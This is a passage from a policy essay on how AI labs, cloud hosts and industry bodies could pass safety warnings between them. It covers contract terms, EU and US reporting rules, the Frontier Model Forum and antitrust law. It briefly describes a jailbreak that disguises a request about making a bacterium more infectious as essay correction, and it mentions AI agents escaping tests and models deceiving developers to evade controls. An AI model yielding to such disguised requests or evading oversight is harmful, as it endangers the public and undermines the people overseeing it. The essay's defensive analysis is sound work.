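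Partners couldn't adopt that list unchanged, because a host needs some results before launch to decide who should have access. MHRA's advice to drug companies is more useful for a host that works with several labs. MHRA recommends that contractors share anonymised inspection findings from one client when the same fault could affect another. Similarly, Amazon could tell OpenAI about an attack without revealing that it first saw the attack on Claude. Redaction can remove details the engineer needs, so the recipient should be able to ask a named person for more.

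**A joint board that can stop a release** is meant to discourage a company from hiding a danger so it can launch sooner. The company gains little by hiding it if its partner can ask for the test results and hold the launch. Microsoft's test in India showed that such a board doesn't work if managers don't bring it the model. The contract needs to list which releases and trials the board covers and say what happens if its members disagree. It also needs a time limit, or a partner with a competing product could use safety as an excuse to delay the launch.

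**Audit rights** make it more likely that a partner will discover a withheld warning, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter withholding. Auditors could compare the dangers that a company recorded internally with the warnings it sent. A lab would be reluctant to let a competitor's staff read those records, so an outside auditor is the obvious choice. GAO's findings suggest that someone should check an auditor who rarely finds anything, and that the contract should require proof of each repair.

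**Protection for employees who report** addresses the fear of losing a job, which the other terms miss. The contract could forbid both companies from punishing an employee who takes a concern to the partner or the joint board. Such a channel might have helped Shane Jones when he reported concerns about DALL-E 3. Microsoft promises to protect employees who raise concerns about its AI safety framework, and lets them report anonymously through its internal channels. But anonymity offers little protection when only a few people know about a flaw. Employees may also struggle to enforce a promise between two companies unless it is in their employment contracts too.

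A **survival clause** keeps the duty to pass on warnings in force after the partnership ends. Customers may still be running an old model, and former partners have more reason to keep quiet because they are now only competitors. According to the MHRA, a drug company must still be able to get its safety records when an agreement ends, and a company that acquires a medicine must be able to get that medicine's records. An AI contract could similarly require a former host to keep its misuse records for a fixed period and both companies to maintain a contact for warnings. The companies will still stop meeting the duty if nobody staffs the contact or if a new owner of either company doesn't know about the duty.

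### One finding under two contracts

Suppose a cloud host sells a lab's model alongside its own. A contractor reviewing suspicious accounts sees that a customer got the lab's model to explain how to make a bacterium more infectious. The customer had disguised the request as a student's essay that needed correcting.

Under a contract with all nine terms, the time limit for reporting starts when the contractor notices the trick. By Tuesday, the host's safety team has told the lab's safety team which version of the model is affected, what kind of danger the trick poses and how often it works. The safety exception and the customer's own terms allow the team to include the prompt, without the customer's name. The team leaves out the model's answer because the lab can reproduce it and nobody else needs it.

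The lab finds that the trick also works on its own website. On Wednesday it sends the host a finished filter but keeps the training examples to itself. The lab had planned to release a new version of the model on Thursday, but the joint board holds it until it passes the same test.

Meanwhile the host tries the prompt on the other models it sells. It fixes its own model, which the contract allows, and warns a second lab without naming the first. Months later, an auditor compares the host's records with the messages the lab received. Even if the host had ended the partnership on Tuesday afternoon, it would still have had to cooperate.

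The outcome is different when the contract has only a confidentiality clause, which forbids each company to give the other's secrets to outsiders. The clause probably doesn't stop the host from telling the lab about a fault in the lab's own model, but it doesn't require the host to tell the lab. In this case, the contractor tells a manager, who suspends the customer's account. A lawyer points out that the prompt belongs to the customer and asks for time to check whether the host can send it to the lab.

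The host then adds a filter to its own service, which makes its customers safer and lets it truthfully advertise that its version of the model has better protection. The lab's website remains open to the same attack, and the new version comes out on Thursday with the flaw still in it. The host's model team may use the prompt to improve its own product. No one tells the second lab about the weakness, because the lawyer thinks it might count as the first lab's secret.

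The lab may still get a warning under this contract, because an engineer at the host might know someone at the lab and call them on Monday evening. But the call would depend on a friendship and on the engineer's willingness to risk trouble with the lawyers.

### What the law requires

Laws could fill some of the gaps in a contract. The table shows who has to tell whom under the main European and American rules as of December 2026.

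| Rule | Who must inform | Who must be told | Time limit | Do partners or rivals hear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Makers of general-purpose models | Companies that build the model into their own systems; regulators on request | None in the article; information must be up to date | Partners that build on the model; rivals only if they do too |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
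| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 73 | Users and providers of high-risk systems | Users tell the provider, then the authorities; providers tell the authorities | Users immediately; providers within 2 to 15 days | The system's provider |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | No |
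| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours | No |

Article 53 is the only one of these rules that requires a lab to inform its commercial partners regularly. When Microsoft builds OpenAI's model into Copilot, OpenAI has to give Microsoft enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet Microsoft's own legal duties. Article 53 is less clearly useful to a host that only resells a model in a catalogue, because the article refers to companies that integrate the model into an AI system.

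The required information is also fairly basic. The Act's minimum list includes the tasks a model is meant for, its acceptable uses, its architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. Results from adversarial tests are on a separate list for regulators. The article also protects trade secrets, so a lab can argue about how much detail a partner needs. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed, a lab should normally answer a builder's request for further necessary information within 14 days. That is too slow for a jailbreak already in use, and it only helps a builder who knows enough to make a request.

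Incident reports go to governments, and the same code turns Article 55's "undue delay" into deadlines for the first report. A lab has two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Labs that sign the code also agree to tell the companies that build on their models how to report incidents to the labs, but this doesn't oblige those partners to report anything.

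The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, come closer to the duty in medicines. A business that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident has to tell the system's provider first. But the provider may be a software company that built the system on a lab's model, and the lab might not hear about the incident. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most uses, so partners can't safely rely on them yet.

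California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to escape controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments for new models, which partners and rivals can read. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, so a rival could learn something from another lab's accident, but perhaps a year late and without the technical details.

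SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. Someone like Jones, who tested an image generator in his spare time, might not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline than California's law, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Neither state requires a developer to warn its cloud host or a competitor.

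None of these laws would clearly have required the host in the example to tell the lab about the jailbreak. Article 53 requires the lab to give information to companies that build on its model, but doesn't require those companies to give information to the lab. The incident rules mostly apply after serious harm, and the reviewer caught the danger before anyone was hurt. SB 53 requires a model's developer to report, and the host did not develop this model. By contrast, drug companies that work as partners can each have their own duty to report the same case, and each needs the other's help to fulfil it.

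### Safety frameworks and partners' models

Companies' own safety frameworks could also commit them to test a partner's model and report on it. Microsoft updated its framework in February 2026, partly to match the new laws. The company tests its most advanced models for signs that they could help with weapons or cyberattacks, act independently in dangerous ways, escape human control or manipulate people.

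The framework applies these tests to another company's model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. Hosts usually sell a partner's model with far less retraining than that, so the framework doesn't firmly commit Microsoft to running these tests on an unmodified OpenAI or Anthropic model before selling it. Such a model still falls under Microsoft's broader responsible AI programme, which covers everything the company deploys but doesn't guarantee the same tests.

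Microsoft commits to reporting to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate" after a serious incident, but doesn't mention reporting to the lab that made the model. It also says that its response will comply with its contracts, so a strict confidentiality clause could limit what it tells others.

Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, likewise applies to the frontier models Amazon develops itself. So for Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic's framework covers the model, and the two companies' private contract covers what Amazon finds out about it.

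## Can an industry body carry warnings between competitors without breaking antitrust law?

A contract between a lab and its host binds only those two companies, but the same jailbreak may work on models from several labs. Six labs would need 15 separate agreements to cover every pair. If each lab instead signed one agreement with an industry body, six would be enough, and one report could reach all the labs. A central structure also worked better than informal ties in the Galileo satellite project, where several competitors had to share knowledge.

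### What a go-between adds

An industry body can pass on a warning without naming the sender. A lab whose agents escaped from a test may be more willing to describe its mistake if competitors can't tell customers which lab made it. But the sender is easier to guess in a small group. In a body of six, each recipient has only five possible senders to consider, and if the report describes an attack on Claude in Amazon's catalogue, the only likely senders are Anthropic and Amazon.

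The body can also set a standard form for reports, with fields such as the vulnerable model versions, the exact prompt and how often it works. Engineers can then test a report as soon as it arrives, which raises e, the share of the risk that a warning removes, in the earlier inequality. The body's rules can also limit how recipients use a report, as a contract between partners can.

Reaching several labs at once can also change the sender's decision. In the earlier example, a lab withheld a full warning because it would gain $10 million from sending it and lose $15 million. Of that gain, $8 million came from making an incident at one rival less likely. If three rivals have the same flaw, the gain from one warning could be 3 × $8 million + $2 million, or $26 million. The loss would also grow, because three competitors would learn the lab's secrets, but the lab would send the warning if the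 loss stayed below $26 million.

Gordon and colleagues' model predicts that each firm will want to receive reports and send none. Two companies that deal directly may not notice for a long time that the other is withholding reports, since neither knows what the other has found. An industry body can at least count the reports each member sends. It could charge members that receive reports but send none, or show everyone the counts. Expelling those members would be a poor sanction, because their models would keep flaws that other labs had already fixed.

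### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum first arranged briefings on work that members had already published, such as jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on attackers. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information privately, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members' lawyers and technical experts had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections.

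The agreement covers only vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", so a finding about misaligned behaviour is covered only if it counts as a vulnerability or as a sign of dangerous autonomy. The agreement has no category for incidents, so when AI agents escaped from tests in July 2026, a lab could have argued either way about whether it covered a warning. Yet the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) had argued in May that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses than mandatory reporting is.

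The same brief lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including detecting threats, designing red-teaming exercises, repairing members' own systems and generating training examples that close known safety gaps. These limits are hard to enforce for training, because examples that teach a model to refuse requests about nerve agents may also teach it to tell those requests apart from harmless chemistry questions, which makes it a better product.

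The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum used some of this material to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that a student or an attacker might ask. It also planned to test sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier labs.

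Outsiders cannot verify most of this. The Forum has not published the agreement, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that few details of the exchange were public. In its February update, the Forum did not disclose how many warnings members sent, how quickly they arrived or which companies sent them. A member could be sharing only findings that it was about to publish anyway. The Forum says that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms, but in its public updates it has not identified any specific danger that a warning prevented.

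Experts disagree about whether this is enough. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere, ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among priorities for AI security and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It proposed building dedicated systems to connect labs, other industries and government. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that policymakers should instead strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in that answer, but a new body would also have to win the trust of the same companies.

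### Why labs cooperate against model copying

The best-known use of the Forum is the exchange of information between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about model copying, which threatens their own business. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that the three labs were trying to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors. In distillation, a company trains a "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions. Labs often do this with their own models, but it becomes adversarial when an outsider does it on a large scale in breach of the lab's terms.

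Rivals have unusually good reason to exchange warnings about this threat. OpenAI gains little when someone copies Claude, because the cheap imitation competes with ChatGPT too. In the inequality, S is therefore large and G is small. A report might contain account names and patterns of questions, which reveal little about how the sender trains its models. A company copying one leading model also has good reason to try the others, so each lab can expect useful reports in return.

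Stopping the copying could also protect the public. Meserole told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the resulting model openly, anyone can run it without a lab watching for misuse. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that the labs also worry such imitations could threaten national security. It quotes Chinese state media attributing the cooperation to American "anxiety over China's rapid progress".

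Labs have both commercial and safety reasons to share information in this case, so it is weak evidence that they would use the Forum to report their own failures. Sharing this information may also carry more legal risk than sharing a jailbreak. Labs that warn each other about a suspicious customer can each decide separately what to do, but if they agree to refuse that customer, they come close to a group boycott, in which competitors jointly shut someone out. That may be one reason Meserole asked for clearer antitrust guidance and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

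### Bodies with a longer record

American industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centres after a presidential directive in 1998, and banks founded theirs in 1999. A member that notices an attack sends the centre technical details, such as a malicious network address, and the centre can pass them on without the member's name. Each report has a colour code that shows how widely recipients may share it.

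The evidence that such exchanges prevent attacks is limited, partly because messages are easier to count than prevented attacks. The exchanges can also depend heavily on a few contributors. The US government runs its own automated exchange of threat data, and in 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the volume of data shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor stopped sending data.

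Besides forwarding messages, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects and grades each American nuclear plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other utilities. Heads of utilities learn the grades at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. In early 1988, after operators had been found asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO harshly criticised the management of the company that ran the plant. The company's top two executives soon left.

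Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over INPO's first two decades. INPO probably contributed, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. The utilities had an advantage over AI labs because most had regional monopolies when they founded INPO and didn't win customers from each other when a plant performed badly.

Airlines do compete for customers, and aviation uses separate systems to address the fear of punishment and the fear of embarrassment. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and others have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Since 2007 airlines have pooled flight data in a system run by the non-profit MITRE. An airline can compare itself with the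 industry average but can't see another airline's figures.

The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the joint government-industry safety team. The team had studied accident and incident data and promoted new equipment and training. The fall is good evidence for the programme as a whole, but the pooled flight data became available too late to explain much of it.

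| Body | Main mechanism | Pressure on members | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-threat centres | Quick technical alerts, anonymous if needed | Usually weak | Thin |
| INPO | Inspections and grades | Peer pressure and insurance costs | Fewer emergency shutdowns, with several possible causes |
| Aviation reporting and data pooling | A neutral holder removes names | Reduced fear of punishment | Large fall in fatal risk, with several possible causes |
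| Frontier Model Forum | Private exchange within three categories | Not public | Members' own reports of improvements |

AI labs could most easily copy aviation's use of a neutral organization to hold reports. Pilots are willing to report because NASA, rather than the agency that can punish them, runs the system. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues in its May brief that companies will limit what they share if joining an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. But a lab's AI agents can do far more damage than one pilot's mistake, so complete immunity would be much harder to justify for labs.

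Competitors can learn more from meeting than what is on the agenda. Lori Rosenkopf and two colleagues found in a 2001 study of the cellular telephone industry that firms whose engineers sat on the same technical committees were more likely to form alliances later. The firms seem to have learned through committee work what other firms could do and what they wanted. Learning this may help labs build trust, but it is also why antitrust authorities watch such meetings.

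### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had begun talking before that month's public debate about slowing AI down (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*).

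Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A standard for incident reports could fill the largest gap in the Forum's agreement. However, the plans reported in late September did not settle what the Authority could do to a lab that broke its rules, and it is unclear who else could join.

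The model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, and it can fine or expel them. A federal agency supervises it and approves its rules. The labs first wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the later plan as having no government oversight.

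Without legal backing, the Authority would have trouble punishing a member. A broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business, while a lab that left the Authority could keep selling its models. Customers, insurers or cloud hosts could change that by insisting on certification. The Authority would then have power over labs, including ones that had no part in writing its rules.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the leading American AI labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the leading labs deciding what they should be, The Straits Times reports. Other critics think self-regulation is not enough for AI, as Bill Gates said in September.

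### When does US law forbid an exchange?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

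Courts normally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason unless it is part of a price-fixing or similar agreement. The exchange becomes legally risky when it helps competitors coordinate. Suppose OpenAI tells Anthropic that its next model will come out in March at twice the current price. Anthropic could then delay its own launch or raise its own price without fear of losing customers, even if neither company had promised anything. A report that a certain prompt makes both companies' chatbots explain how to build a bomb helps both companies improve their products without helping them coordinate prices or launch dates.

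The table below applies this reasoning to messages a lab might send through an industry body. The ratings are judgements based on the concerns Felstead describes.

| Message | Antitrust risk | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on released models | Low | None needed |
| Account names used by thieves | Low | None needed |
| Detailed test results for an unreleased model | Moderate | The danger found, without scores or launch plans |
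| The cost of running a safety filter | High | How well the filter blocks attacks |
| A release date or planned price | High | Leave it out |
| A proposal that all labs delay a model | Very high | A warning, after which each lab decides alone |

Test results are the hardest information to share legally. Felstead notes a similar difficulty with access to unreleased models, which could let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. A neutral go-between can help by receiving the full results and passing on only a warning about the danger. Managers at the satellite makers protected their secrets in much the same way. For AI labs, this method also reduces the legal risk.

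The antitrust risk also depends on how labs respond to a warning. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one lab finds a dangerous capability, other labs should hear about it and pause similar work. Felstead examined four versions of their plan. If each lab decides independently whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A contract to pause looks like a restriction on output, which courts usually condemn outright. A shared outside auditor whose findings oblige every lab to stop is also risky, though the auditor's independence might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, the labs are safe from antitrust liability.

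Labs can't defend a pause just by saying it would save lives. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, low bids would lead to unsafe structures. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case to argue that agencies should not let other kinds of benefit offset harm to competition. A lab defending an exchange of information about jailbreaks can avoid this problem by pointing out that customers get better products.

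Felstead concludes that most safety cooperation would probably survive an antitrust challenge. But both the government and private parties can sue, and a successful plaintiff can usually collect three times the damage suffered. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a lab not to share a warning, even if the lab would probably win in court.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

AI labs have already been sued over this kind of risk. On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four largest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Six days later, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The alleged slowdown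 could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what the companies said in public. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

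The labs may have a good defense, because executives can support the same policy without agreeing to follow it, and talks about a standards body are not an agreement to delay products. The case also concerns the pace of development, so a ruling against the labs would not make it illegal to report a jailbreak. But the case gives lawyers another reason to be careful, because a lab's question about whether a conversation is legal may end up in a complaint.

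### Exemptions and guidance

Congress has already exempted a similar kind of warning from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to exchange signs of cyberattacks and methods of defence. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanging plans for future competition.

It would probably protect a report about hackers trying to steal a model's weights. A report about a jailbreak that produces a recipe for a nerve agent fits less well, because the danger is to people rather than a computer system. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the existing wording could cover safety research shared between labs, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly.

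The exemption has also become less dependable. The act expired on September 30, 2025, and that November Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. Felstead described the exemption as in place in March 2026, but an exchange that relies on it could lose its protection whenever Congress fails to renew the act in time.

The antitrust agencies also offer less guidance than they used to. In 2000 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on how they would judge cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements they would normally leave alone. An arrangement could qualify, for example, if the partners held no more than 20% of a market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for a joint one. The leading labs would have struggled to qualify, but they could at least have learned from the guidelines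 how the agencies reasoned.

The DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, dissented. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to issue new guidelines, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026), and the FTC listed information sharing as a possible topic. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in November.

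Felstead sets out four ways to reduce the uncertainty:

| Proposal | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the law on joint research | Guarantee the rule of reason, limit damages to the actual loss and allow some safety pauses | Congress must act |
| Copy the cyber-threat exemption | Exempt exchanges meant to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models | Congress must act; companies might stretch the definition of a risk |
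| Issue new guidelines | Describe safety cooperation that the agencies accept | Private parties can still sue |
| Ask for a business review | Get the Department of Justice's view of a particular plan | Slow, and covers only that plan |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, may already help. Felstead thinks it covers work such as designing red-teaming methods together. The Act protects companies that carry out a joint venture under a contract, so a signed agreement like the Forum's might qualify. It doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so a safety pause would need an amendment.

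A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute follows the second proposal. It would let a company share a warning without fear of damages, but the government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. That seems a better balance than complete immunity.

For an exchange limited to warnings, a business review may be the most practical choice. In 2000 the Department of Justice told an electric-power research institute that it had no plans to challenge an exchange of cyber-threat information between energy companies. The institute had promised to keep prices and purchasing plans out of the exchange. The Forum could describe its own exchange in the same way, although it would have to disclose to the government rules it has kept private.

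Most of the unnamed experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted preferred this kind of guidance to an exemption. Some thought existing law was enough, and one wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. The Chamber quotes only a handful of them, so their answers show the range of opinion better than they show how common each view is.

### Could safety cooperation shelter a cartel?

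*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the leading AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". This suspicion has historical support. In 1969 the US government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices through an arrangement they had presented as cooperation to solve a public problem. The carmakers settled by agreeing to stop.

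Safety standards can also keep out competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring paid for new members to join a fire-safety association and vote down a proposal to approve plastic pipe. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the leading steel pipe maker could be liable under antitrust law. A frontier AI body could similarly exclude smaller labs by requiring tests that only the richest labs can afford, or that suit the way those labs build models.

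A warning exchange gives its members less room to do this, because it doesn't decide who may sell a model. But a lab outside the Frontier Model Forum may have the same flaw as its members and never hear about it, which leaves its product more dangerous as well as less competitive. Opening the exchange to everyone would increase the risk that a working attack leaks. A reasonable compromise would be to admit any company that can keep the information secure, and to send outsiders a repair or a general warning when the full attack is too dangerous to share. The Forum's planned trial with non-members is a step in that direction.

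European law makes a similar distinction but uses different rules. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements and coordination that restrict competition, but allows them if the benefits are large enough and consumers get a fair share. A separate regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%. The largest labs could easily exceed this, so they would have to assess for themselves whether an exchange was legal. Even a single disclosure of future prices or plans could break the law.

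In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The three companies had met regularly to develop technology that cleans exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue, and had also agreed on the sizes of the AdBlue tanks. The Commission did not object to them standardising the opening through which drivers fill the tank. For AI labs, a common format for jailbreak reports is much like that standard opening, while an agreement on how good their safeguards need to be is closer to the agreement on tank sizes.
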